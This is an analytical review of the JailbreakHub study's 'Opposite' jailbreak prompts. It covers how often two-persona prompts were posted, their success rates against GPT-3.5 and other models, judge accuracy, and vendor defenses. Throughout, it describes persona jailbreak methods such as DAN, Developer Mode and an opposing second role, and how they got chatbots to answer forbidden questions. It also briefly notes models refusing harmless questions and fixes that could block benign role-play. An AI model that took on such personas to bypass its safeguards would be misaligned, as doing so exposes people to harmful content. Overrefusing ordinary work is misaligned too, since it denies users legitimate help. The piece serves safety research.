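# "Opposite" jailbreak prompts in the JailbreakHub study: two-persona prompts, how common they were, how well they worked and how vendors responded

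## What did the JailbreakHub study set out to measure?

JailbreakHub is a framework for collecting, sorting and testing jailbreak prompts, which are texts that people write to make a chatbot give answers its safety rules forbid. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it to study the jailbreak prompts that ordinary users share. Four of the five researchers work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, and the fifth works at the data-storage company NetApp. They wanted to know where the prompts circulate, who posts them, what tricks they use, how often they succeed against well-known models, and whether the companies behind those models had managed to stop them. They also sorted the prompts by wording into groups, one of which, "Opposite", consists of prompts that set up two conflicting roles.

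### How a chatbot learns to refuse, and how users got around it

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of text, some of it unsafe, and without further training the model may answer a harmful request as readily as any other. They therefore add safety training. In the simplest form, they show the model sample requests and replies, mostly ordinary ones plus a small number of harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model to make each word of the sample reply more probable. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger of their three models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts. The models also began refusing over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, because training on one prompt changes the reply to any other prompt that the model treats as similar.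 A second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce replies that human raters prefer. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.

The model acquires a tendency in this way, and that tendency depends heavily on wording. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for exactly the same pyrotechnic data. The model refused the one that sounded slightly more malicious and fully answered the other. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI has moved away from training its models simply to comply or refuse, but that was the standard approach when the prompts in the JailbreakHub study were circulating. No replacement has solved the problem either. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models and warned against treating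 any of the methods as a solved, reliable defense.

A jailbreak prompt exploits that dependence. The user adds a block of text to a question the chatbot would normally decline, and the chatbot answers. Metz (2023) explained in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that the word comes from unlocking iPhones to install unapproved apps. Metz profiled Alex Albert, a computer science student who opened the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. Albert gathered prompts there from Reddit and other forums, and visitors could add their own and vote on how well each one worked. The site later became one of the study's sources.

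The best-known jailbreak is older than the site. ChatGPT went public on November 30, 2022, and within a month, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, someone had posted a long role-play prompt on Reddit that introduced "DAN", short for "do anything now". DAN is a persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to speak as, and the prompt describes this character as free of the usual rules. Its inventor was a 22-year-old college student who gave only the name Walker to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023). Within days some users found that the prompt had stopped working. Walker and others suspected OpenAI of closing the gap; the company declined to comment. Redditors reworded the text until it worked again and numbered the results like software releases. DAN 5.0, which added a scoring game, went viral in February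 2023, the month in which Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, described the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT as still updating the character. Developers were patching just as steadily, though "it's never possible to patch every hole", as the computer scientist Bo Li told Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?*

### What the researchers collected

Most earlier academic work had either studied fewer than 100 jailbreak prompts from a single source or built software to generate new ones. Shen and colleagues argued that prompts already in circulation deserved attention first because anyone can find them, they work without further tuning, and the generating software often starts from them.

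Their framework has three steps: data collection, prompt analysis and response evaluation. For prompt analysis, the researchers measured the length and meaning of the prompts, traced how they spread between sites, and grouped those with similar wording. They call each group of prompts a "community". For response evaluation, they put forbidden questions to several models with a jailbreak prompt attached and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of questions that the model answered. A reply that only described the topic did not count as an answer. They used 30 questions for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited at the time, including malware, fraud, and legal and financial advice.

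The version of the study that appeared at a computer security conference in 2024 draws on 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 1,405 count as jailbreak prompts. They come from 14 sources:

- three Reddit forums: r/ChatGPT, r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTJailbreak;
- six servers on Discord, a chat platform whose servers people join through invite links;
- three websites for sharing prompts: AIPRM, FlowGPT and Jailbreak Chat;
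- two public datasets that other people had compiled.

The researchers mostly relied on users' own labels to decide what counted as a jailbreak prompt. On r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, they took posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and on Discord they looked for similar tags. They took every FlowGPT prompt tagged "jailbreak" and every AIPRM prompt with that word in its title, description or text. They counted everything on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and Jailbreak Chat because both are dedicated to jailbreaks. Two researchers manually checked the two datasets and found two jailbreak prompts. Two researchers also reviewed the prompts that their software had extracted from Reddit posts.

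This is a sensible way to handle a category that, as Shen and colleagues admitted in their first version, has no strict definition. However, it makes the overall proportion of jailbreak prompts, 9.28% of the collection, hard to interpret. From r/ChatGPT, the researchers kept only posts with a jailbreak-type tag, so all 176 prompts from that forum are jailbreaks, compared with 25 of the 3,930 prompts from AIPRM. The percentage depends on how the team sampled each site, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how common jailbreaks are among the prompts that people share.

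Users can mislabel prompts, so the researchers ran a check. They drew 200 regular prompts and 200 jailbreak prompts at random and had three people label each one independently. The labelers reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. This statistic equals 1 when raters always agree and is about 0 when they agree no more often than chance, so the three people clearly had a similar idea of what a jailbreak prompt looks like. But kappa measures how well the labelers agreed with each other, not with the user tags, so it does not give the share of tags that were wrong. The first version of the paper, with less than half the data, reports the same sample sizes and the same kappa, so the check quite possibly dates from then and does not cover the prompts that the team added later.

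Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that amateurs were involved. However, 28 accounts shared jailbreak prompts over more than 100 days, posting nine each on average. The most active, a Discord account, refined and shared 36 across three servers between February and October 2023.

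### Two versions with different data

The paper has two versions with the same title, and secondary accounts may draw on either. The first is a preprint from August 2023. The second, dated May 2024, is the much larger version for the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). CISPA's record lists *Do Anything Now* (2024) as a CCS paper.

| | First version (August 2023) | CCS version (May 2024) |
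|---|---|---|
| Period of collection | December 2022 to May 2023 | December 2022 to December 2023 |
| All prompts | 6,387 | 15,140 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 666 | 1,405 |
| of these, from Reddit | 205 | 425 |
| from Discord | 295 | 469 |
| from websites | 164 | 509 |
| from datasets | 2 | 2 |
| Communities, all sizes | 74 | 131 |
| Main communities | 8 | 11 |
| Prompts tested per main community | 3 | 5 |
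| Questions put to each model | 46,800 | 107,250 |
| Models | 5 | 6 |

Both versions cover ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. The CCS version adds Google's PaLM2 and repeats the ChatGPT tests on two later snapshots (dated, fixed releases of a model), so only that version provides evidence on whether OpenAI's defenses improved.

The two versions disagree on some points. In the first, Shen and colleagues reported that jailbreak prompts were moving from public platforms to private ones, chiefly Discord, and getting shorter. In the CCS version, they reported that prompts were moving to public prompt-sharing websites, which supplied over 75% of new jailbreak prompts in the months from September 2023, and getting longer each month. Both findings may be correct, because the later version covers extra months in which FlowGPT's count rose from 66 jailbreak prompts to 405, nearly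 half of the growth between versions. But a reader who sees the claim that jailbreak prompts are moving to private platforms, without the version named, is seeing the earlier finding and may not know that the same team later reported a different trend.

Success rates carry the same risk, but it is harder to notice. The first version averages ASR over 24 prompts, three from each of eight communities, while the CCS version averages it over 55. The researchers also redid the grouping on the larger collection, so communities with the same name in both versions, including "Opposite", can contain different prompts. Two different figures for "Opposite" may therefore both be correct, and a difference between them is weak evidence that anything outside the study changed.

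### What the sample cannot show

The dataset counts the prompts that people posted and has no figures on how often anyone used them. A prompt that nobody read would add one to the total, just like a prompt used in thousands of chats. The gap between posting and use could be wide. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, and the jailbreak prompts that the team took from it came from 183 accounts. What the other members did with the prompts is unknown. The votes on Jailbreak Chat and the comment threads under posts, where Shen and colleagues noticed that people often argued over whether a prompt worked, are at best hints of use.

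The study also missed most private sharing. To find Discord servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 results with the most members, and kept the six that had channels for collecting prompts. This left out smaller servers, unlisted servers and direct messages. The gap probably matters because some posters on the servers the team could read asked others not to pass certain prompts on to public sites, to avoid detection. One community of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Prompts that were kept more private would never have entered the data.

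A "first seen" date in this study is the date a prompt became visible to the researchers, which may be weeks after it was first posted. Walker posted DAN on Reddit in December 2022, but the earliest prompt in the community that holds DAN and its close variants dates from January 8, 2023, and the study's r/ChatGPT material starts only in February. The collection method depended on tags and a standard format, and it seems to have missed the original post. Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023, and the whole collection ends that December, a limit stated in the paper.

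The sample leans heavily toward ChatGPT. The researchers picked forums and servers by searching for "ChatGPT", and on FlowGPT, where users must name the model that a prompt is for, about 90% of the jailbreak prompts were for GPT-3.5. The tests on other companies' models therefore show how well prompts written mainly for ChatGPT worked on them. People who set out to jailbreak those models may have written quite different prompts.

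Prompts in the "Opposite" community tell the chatbot to play two roles. The chatbot responds normally in the first role and consistently opposes that response in the second.

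## How well did the "Opposite" prompts work?

In the first version of the study, "Opposite" prompts got GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to answer 68.6% of the forbidden questions, compared with 41.0% without a jailbreak prompt. Four of the other seven main communities had higher success rates. Shen and colleagues gave no other numerical success rate for "Opposite" in either version, and this one is based on only three prompts.

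### How the test worked

The 13 forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy were illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography, political lobbying, privacy violations, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions. The researchers left out child sexual abuse. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each scenario, and the researchers checked by hand that they were relevant. Answers to some of the 390 questions would be much more dangerous than others, since one asks how to make an untraceable poison and another asks how to structure a will to pay less inheritance tax.

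In the first version, Shen and colleagues represented each community with its earliest prompt, its latest and the one whose wording was closest to the rest of the group. For the CCS version, they added two more at random. They asked every question five times with each prompt, which gave 5,850 replies for each community and model in the first version and 9,750 in the CCS version (13 × 30 × 5 × 5).

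Besides the ASR, the study reported a baseline (ASR-B), which is the share of questions the model answers without a jailbreak prompt, and ASR-Max, the ASR of the single most effective prompt. In the illegal-activity scenario on GPT-3.5, 30 questions were each asked five times, giving 150 replies, and the baseline of 0.053 corresponds to 8 answers. With all 55 jailbreak prompts of the CCS version there were 8,250 replies, and the ASR of 0.517 means that about 4,265 of them were answers. The best prompt got an answer every time, so ASR-Max is 1.000. ASR-Max applies to an attacker who already knows which of the 55 prompts to pick, so it is a poor guide to a typical attacker's success.

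### The result for "Opposite"

The community figures in the first version come from a table about content filters, which lists each community's attack success rate on GPT-3.5 before any filtering.

| Community | What its prompts do | ASR on GPT-3.5 (first version) |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced" | combine several tricks, such as a pretend developer mode | 0.876 |
| "Virtualization" | set the conversation in a fictional world | 0.846 |
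| "Toxic" | demand profanity in every sentence | 0.809 |
| "Start Prompt" | rely on a distinctive opening prompt | 0.766 |
| "Opposite" | add a second role that opposes the first | 0.686 |
| "Guidelines" | replace the vendor's instructions with new ones | 0.662 |
| "Anarchy" | ask for amoral answers | 0.515 |
| "Basic" | introduce DAN or a close variant | 0.508 |
| No jailbreak prompt | | 0.410 |

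The eight communities average 0.708, so "Opposite" was slightly below average. Its prompts were fairly short, at 443 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) against 923 for "Advanced", but length probably doesn't explain the gap, because "Toxic" prompts were shorter still and did better. Across the 55 prompts of the CCS version, the correlation between length and ASR was also weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. The two-answer format, in which a prompt asks for a normal answer and an unrestricted one in the same reply, can't explain the gap by itself, because the most representative prompts of "Advanced", "Virtualization" and "Start Prompt" also use it, and all three communities scored higher.

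Three prompts are a weak basis for ranking a community that had 19 at the time. The 5,850 replies give a more precise estimate only for those three, and individual prompts differed enormously. In the CCS version, 37 of the 55 prompts had an ASR above 0.800 on GPT-3.5, and 15 of those were above 0.950. The average across all 55 was only 0.685, so the other 18 must have averaged below 0.33. An average of 0.686 over three prompts could therefore come from two that nearly always worked and one that mostly failed. A different choice of three might have moved "Opposite" several places up or down the table.

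The CCS version, with five prompts per community, should have given a firmer figure. But it shows success by community only as heatmaps, which are grids of colored cells, and the text gives no number for "Opposite". What it does give is the average over all 11 main communities for each model:

| Model | ASR-B | ASR | Gain | ASR-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.275 | 0.998 |
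| GPT-4 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.243 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.179 | 0.950 |
| ChatGLM | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.084 | 0.973 |
| PaLM2 | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.027 | 0.910 |
| Dolly | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.013 | 0.939 |

The average prompt helped most on OpenAI's two models, as expected, since people wrote most of these prompts for ChatGPT. Dolly had almost no resistance even without a jailbreak prompt. On PaLM2 the average prompt achieved very little, but the best one reached 0.910.

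### What the averages hide

GPT-3.5's baseline of 0.410 combines two different groups of scenarios. The model refused nearly all questions about illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations. Its baseline averages 0.09 over those six scenarios and 0.69 over the other seven. For political lobbying the baseline was 0.967, meaning the model answered almost every question without a jailbreak. OpenAI's policy prohibited these uses, but the model had apparently not learned to refuse them.

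Jailbreak prompts had little room to raise the average in the seven lenient scenarios. In the first version, they raised it from 0.69 to 0.79 there and from 0.09 to 0.61 in the six strict scenarios, which accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement.

There is no printed breakdown of the "Opposite" result by scenario, but a lower limit for the six strict scenarios can be calculated. Even if "Opposite" prompts got an answer to every question in the seven lenient scenarios, they would have needed an ASR of 0.32 in the strict ones, more than three times the baseline, to reach 0.686 overall. So if the scoring was sound, the prompts got GPT-3.5 to answer questions that it normally refused.

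In some scenarios, jailbreak prompts lowered the attack success rate (ASR). For political lobbying on GPT-3.5, it fell from 0.967 without a jailbreak prompt to 0.896 with one in the CCS version. Shen and colleagues read the replies and attributed the drop to badly designed prompts. In one case, a persona for sexual role-play declined to write campaign emails because that was not its purpose. They still called political lobbying the scenario most vulnerable to jailbreaking, because its ASR across the six models, 0.855, was the highest of the 13 scenarios. But the six baselines for that scenario average 0.930, so overall the models answered these questions less often with a jailbreak prompt than without one.

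### Toxic replies

The researchers also measured how offensive the replies were, using Google's Perspective API, which scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or above. In the CCS version, over 13% of "Opposite" replies were toxic. Only "Toxic" (over 22%) and "Narrative" (over 19%) had higher rates. "Narrative" is a newer community whose prompts demand answers in a narrative style. In the first version, the rates were over 10% for "Opposite" and over 20% for "Toxic".

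Shen and colleagues attributed the "Opposite" result to the second role, which disparages ChatGPT's original reply. This is plausible, since a character told to oppose a polite answer can easily end up insulting it. The researchers didn't report separate scores for the two halves of each reply, which would have tested the idea.

The share of "Basic" replies that were toxic is 1% in the first version and 0.01% in the CCS version, with no explanation in either for the hundredfold difference. In the CCS version, 0.01% would be about one reply out of 9,750. The prompts behind the two figures may differ, or someone may have written the fraction 0.01 as 0.01%. "Opposite" replies were toxic far more often than "Basic" ones on either figure, but the ratio is too uncertain to quote.

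Toxicity is also a poor measure of how dangerous a reply is. Mu (2026) pointed out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can use toxic language without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be neutral in tone.

### How far to trust the scoring

Each model produced 107,250 replies, too many for people to read. The researchers used ChatGLM, which was also one of the models under test, to label each reply "yes" or "no" for whether it answered the question.

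The researchers checked their judge, ChatGLM, against 400 replies they had labeled by hand. Without examples, it matched their labels only 60.5% of the time because it counted nearly every reply as an answer. With 15 labeled examples, its accuracy rose to 89.8%, with a precision of 0.909 (the share of replies it counted as answers that really were) and a recall of 0.924 (the share of real answers it recognized). These figures imply that it wrongly counted about 22 of the 400 replies as answers and missed about 18 real ones. These errors almost cancel out, so the overall averages are probably not far off. The accuracy figure may be slightly too high, though, because the researchers chose to use 15 examples after that number did best on this check. Both versions of the paper also report identical results for the check, so the researchers probably ran it before they added the later prompts and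 model.

A single community's average is less reliable, because errors on one kind of reply may not cancel out. ChatGLM evidently classified plain refusals well, since in the fraud scenario it labeled only about one of GPT-3.5's 150 baseline replies as an answer. Its mistakes were probably mostly on replies that were harder to classify, and "Opposite" prompts are likely to produce many of those.

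A two-answer reply can contain both a refusal and a full answer. The study's definition makes this a success, since the user gets the information, but a judge that must give one verdict may label it a failure because of the refusal. The judge may also label a reply a success when the second persona boasts of having no limits and insults the first but offers nothing of substance. In the lenient scenarios, the normal role may answer the question by itself, and the reply then counts as a successful jailbreak although the second persona contributed nothing. Shen and colleagues did not report the judge's accuracy by community, so it is unclear whether 0.686 is too high or too low.

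Developer Mode prompts, the type at the center of the "Advanced" community, usually ask for two answers as well. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) dropped one from their analysis of the model MPT 7B because its measured success rate was "low and overestimated". They did not say whether the prompt's layout caused the overestimate.

Later work on jailbreak judges shows how much can depend on this choice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, assembled 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini had not openly refused a jailbreak attempt, and labeled them by hand. Only 73, or 22%, gave a complete answer to the original question. The researchers then compared several automatic judges on this set:

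- The JailbreakHub judging prompt, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, had a recall of 0%. It did not recognize a single successful jailbreak.
- The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakRadar, recognized nearly all of them but also accepted most of the failures. Its precision and recall imply that it would have reported a success rate of about 92%.

The first result does not estimate the error in the JailbreakHub study, which used a different judge model with 15 examples and included plain refusals. Still, when asked the same yes-or-no question, ChatGLM without examples accepted almost everything, while GPT-4o mini missed every success.

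Mu tested six evaluators on the same 330 replies, using the same judge model for the five that needed a general-purpose one. StrongREJECT, one of those five, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 85.0%, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 37.5% for it with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The change of judge model is the most likely reason, though other settings may have differed too. Evaluators still disagreed when they shared a judge model. JADES was the most accurate at 95.2%, while JailbreakBench reached 85.5%, and over a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

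Huang and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to text in a reply that is unrelated to the original question. Their system extracts the relevant passages and judges only those. The judging step alone was 87.9% accurate, and the full system reached 97.3%. They measured this on their own dataset, where JADES beat their system in Mu's comparison, so the exact gain may not carry over. The problem is very relevant to "Opposite" prompts, which routinely pair the unrestricted answer with a normal one. Neither paper gives separate results for two-answer replies.

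### Why a second persona might work

The main explanation for why persona prompts work comes from a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt. *Jailbroken* proposes that a model's training objectives can compete. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful requests. A persona prompt makes these goals conflict, because refusing also means breaking character and disobeying the user. An "Opposite" prompt might sharpen the conflict, since the normal role can give the usual refusal and the second role is told to contradict it. This is an extrapolation from a general hypothesis, and Wei and colleagues did not show it for this community.

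Their second proposed cause, mismatched generalization, applies to requests in a form that safety training did not cover, such as an encoded message. It seems to fit personas in plain English less well.

Ball and colleagues later looked for the mechanism behind jailbreaks inside four open models. For each type of jailbreak, they measured how adding it to harmful requests changed a model's internal activations, and averaged the changes into a "jailbreak vector". They then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed other jailbreaks that had previously worked. On Vicuna 13B, subtracting the Developer Mode vector cut the success rate from 100% to about 1%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 66%. They took this kind of transfer as a sign that different jailbreaks may share a mechanism. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks also made harmful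 requests look less harmful internally, but jailbreaks that caused a bigger shift were not reliably more effective.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) concluded instead, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained small classifiers to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the model's internal state after it had read the prompt but before it replied. On five newer open models, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time for familiar types of attack, but they often did worse than guessing on types they had not seen in training.

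Both sets of results could be right. Subtracting a jailbreak vector may simply push the model back toward refusing, which would work against many attacks even if they succeeded for different reasons. Predicting success on an unfamiliar attack is a harder test of a common cause, and the evidence from that test suggests the attacks don't share one. Neither result does much to confirm competing objectives in particular. Ball and colleagues' vectors transferred between attacks that Wei and colleagues attributed to competing objectives and attacks they attributed to mismatched generalization.

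None of this work isolates the effect of the second persona. Kirch and colleagues found that a Developer Mode prompt was the most successful of their 35 methods against Llama 3.1 8B, with a success rate of 40% compared with a median of 4%. But Developer Mode prompts also use a false backstory and a claim of special permission, so their success may not come from the two-answer format. A direct test would compare the unrestricted role alone with both roles together, on the same questions, and score each half of the reply separately. Shen and colleagues did not run that comparison in either version.

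## What did vendors' fixes change, and did they last?

In the first version of the study, the best of three external safeguards stopped fewer than one in five of the "Opposite" attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 had a much larger effect, cutting the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from 0.671 to 0.103, apparently because the model had begun refusing the prompts regardless of the question that came with them. Later tests of well-known hand-written prompts found similar protection in some newer models and very little in others.

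### Filters around the model

Shen and colleagues tried three external safeguards on GPT-3.5, each of which checks a different part of the exchange:

- The OpenAI moderation endpoint reads only the model's reply. It checks for 11 kinds of content, including violence, sexuality, hate and harassment, and flags the reply if it finds any of them.
- The OpenChatKit moderation model, released by the company Together, reads both the question and the reply. It has five labels, from "casual" to "needs intervention", and only the last one blocks the reply.
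- NeMo-Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. The researchers used its jailbreak guardrail, which asks a second language model whether a question breaks the usage policy before the chatbot replies. Their second model was the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, the same snapshot they were trying to protect, which may be one reason the guardrail did so little.

The first version lists how much each safeguard lowered the ASR of each community:

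| Community | OpenAI endpoint | OpenChatKit | NeMo-Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| "Toxic" | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| "Virtualization" | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| "Advanced" | 0.023 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| "Anarchy" | 0.013 | 0.058 | 0.091 |
| "Guidelines" | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| "Start Prompt" | 0.004 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| "Basic" | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

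The endpoint cut the "Opposite" ASR from 0.686 to 0.564. This drop of 0.122 was the endpoint's largest for any community and nearly half of its total reduction across all eight. The ASR was still well above GPT-3.5's 0.410 with no jailbreak prompt.

Shen and colleagues wrote that all three safeguards consistently did better on "Opposite" and "Virtualization". "Opposite" was the only community among the top three for every safeguard, so the claim is fair there. It is wrong for "Virtualization" under NeMo-Guardrails, which did best on "Anarchy" and "Guidelines" and made its second-smallest cut, 0.005, on "Virtualization".

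The eight cuts in the NeMo-Guardrails column average 0.032, but the study's overall figure for this safeguard is 0.019. Every community contributed the same number of replies, so the two averages should match, as they do for the other two safeguards. The 0.045 for "Opposite" is therefore less certain than its figures for those two.

The researchers suggested that "Opposite" replies were easier to detect because they were more often toxic. This fits the endpoint's training data, which mostly concerned sexuality, hate, harassment and violence. But "Toxic" replies were toxic about twice as often, and the endpoint's reduction for them was less than half as large. The kind of toxicity may matter more than the amount. A persona that disparages another speaker comes closer to harassment than one that swears in every sentence, which may not be aimed at anyone. With only three prompts per community,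 one prompt with unusually abusive replies could also explain the difference.

In the CCS version, the average cuts were 0.091 for the endpoint, 0.030 for OpenChatKit and 0.019 for NeMo-Guardrails. Shen and colleagues did not break these down by community. The NeMo-Guardrails figures are identical to the first version's in every scenario, although the number of prompts had more than doubled, so the team probably carried them over.

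The average amount by which the endpoint reduced prompts' success rates nearly tripled between versions of the paper, and the reduction for the most effective prompt rose from 0.056 to 0.431. That prompt was apparently the same in both versions, since its success rates before filtering are identical in the two tables. OpenAI may have updated the endpoint in the meantime.

When the endpoint blocked answers to health questions, it was probably reacting to the persona's language, because health advice is not one of the categories it checks. It blocked none of the answers that GPT-3.5 gave to these questions without a jailbreak prompt, but with the most effective prompt attached, it cut the success rate by 0.833. A filter like that can catch an abusive persona but will miss a polite one that gives equally harmful information. Shen and colleagues described a similar gap, in which a reply suggested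 what kind of racist material to write but contained no explicit hate speech.

### The November 2023 snapshot

OpenAI also changed the model. For the CCS version, the researchers repeated their tests on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, using the 55 prompts from the main communities and 129 from smaller ones.

| Snapshot (2023) | ASR-B | ASR, main communities | ASR-Max, main | ASR, smaller communities | ASR-Max, smaller |
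|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| June 13 | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| November 6 | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

GPT-3.5's June snapshot was barely harder to jailbreak than its March one. On the November snapshot, adding a jailbreak prompt to a question made the model only a quarter as likely, on average, to answer it. Of the 55 main prompts, 39 fell to success rates below 0.1, including the ones that had worked best before. The other 16 cannot have averaged more than 0.36, which is also below the rate for plain questions.

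Shen and colleagues then attached the failed prompts to harmless questions, such as a simple addition problem. The model still refused, so they inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognizes jailbreak prompts.

The model did not refuse more harmful questions when they came without a jailbreak prompt, which suggests that OpenAI had not mainly taught it to recognize more of them. Less common prompts also kept working more often, and three from the smaller communities still had an ASR above 0.8. That would fit a protection that depended on familiar wording. The study also found that the protection was weaker against reworded prompts.

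But it's unclear whether this safeguard was a separate filter or the result of training GPT-3.5 to refuse messages that look like jailbreak prompts. Later evidence from another model shows that training could produce this behavior. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on their own hardware, without a vendor's filter. The model answered all the questions in a category about concealing the use of AI when they were asked plainly, but none when they came with any of three popular jailbreak prompts. The researchers suggested that Meta's safety training had taught the model to reject certain prompts without considering the question.

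OpenAI may have had the study's prompts, because the team had told the company about its findings by August 2023, three months before the new snapshot. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the prompts, but if it did, the November result would overstate how well the safeguard recognized new ones. When the team submitted the CCS version, LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, was the only model developer that had acknowledged the team's report.

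Few people attach a jailbreak prompt to a harmless question, so refusing to do arithmetic in those cases may matter little. The greater risk is that fixes also block ordinary role-play. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to regular prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, and the researchers warned that this would make the two hard to tell apart. A detector broad enough to catch new variants could therefore block some harmless fiction as well. The stable baseline shows that GPT-3.5 did not start refusing more plain questions, but the researchers did not report how it treated regular role-play prompts.

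The researchers also gave no snapshot result for "Opposite" alone. However, their table shows that no main-community prompt exceeded 0.477 on the November snapshot, so the five "Opposite" prompts averaged at most that. If they resembled the rest, their average was much lower. The last "Opposite" prompt in the data dates from August 20, 2023, eleven weeks before the November update, so the update can't explain why the researchers found no later ones.

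The improvement also didn't reach everyone at once. According to Chu and colleagues, developers who requested GPT-3.5 from OpenAI without naming a snapshot kept getting the June version until February 16, 2024. The researchers tested a range of jailbreak methods every two weeks from January to August 2024. Around the February switch, nearly all the methods became less effective, and the hand-written prompts largely stopped working. After that, the results fluctuated only slightly. GPT-4 stayed on one snapshot throughout, and its results hardly changed. In these tests, old prompts lost their effect mainly when OpenAI replaced the model, while several months of public exposure alone made little difference.

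### Broader defenses after 2023

Vendors have since tried broader defenses than recognizing known prompts. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models gave a user's text much the same authority as the developer's instructions. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict, with the developer ranked above the user and the user above text from tools or websites. They reported greater resistance even to types of attack left out of the training. An "Opposite" prompt comes from the user, so a model trained this way should not let the second role override a developer's rule. The ranking helps less if the developer has given no instruction that the prompt contradicts.

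Anthropic instead improved the filters around the model. For its Constitutional Classifiers, published in January 2025, it wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples from them, and trained filters for both prompts and replies. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic described a version that needed less computing power and refused 0.05% of such traffic. These filters are far stronger than the ones in the JailbreakHub study, but Anthropic designed them mainly to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the study's 13 scenarios cover other subjects.

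OpenAI now combines refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal activations to detect cyber abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more effort into the model itself, which refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra system card attributes the improvement to new safety training and says the model also holds up better over longer tasks. These percentages cover requests for prohibited help with cyberattacks, so they are not directly comparable with the 2023 snapshot results.

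### Old prompts on newer models

Independent tests give a better idea of what happened to the old hand-written prompts. Chu and colleagues tested the three prompts with the most votes on Jailbreak Chat, using 160 forbidden questions on nine models. One of them, AIM, tells the model to speak as a single amoral character. The other two, Devmoderanti and Devmode v2, are Developer Mode prompts, which usually use the two-answer format. These two are the closest match to "Opposite" prompts in the tests, though the researchers did not identify any of the three as belonging to the "Opposite" community.

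| Model | No jailbreak prompt | AIM | Devmoderanti | Devmode v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ChatGLM3 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| PaLM2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
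| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

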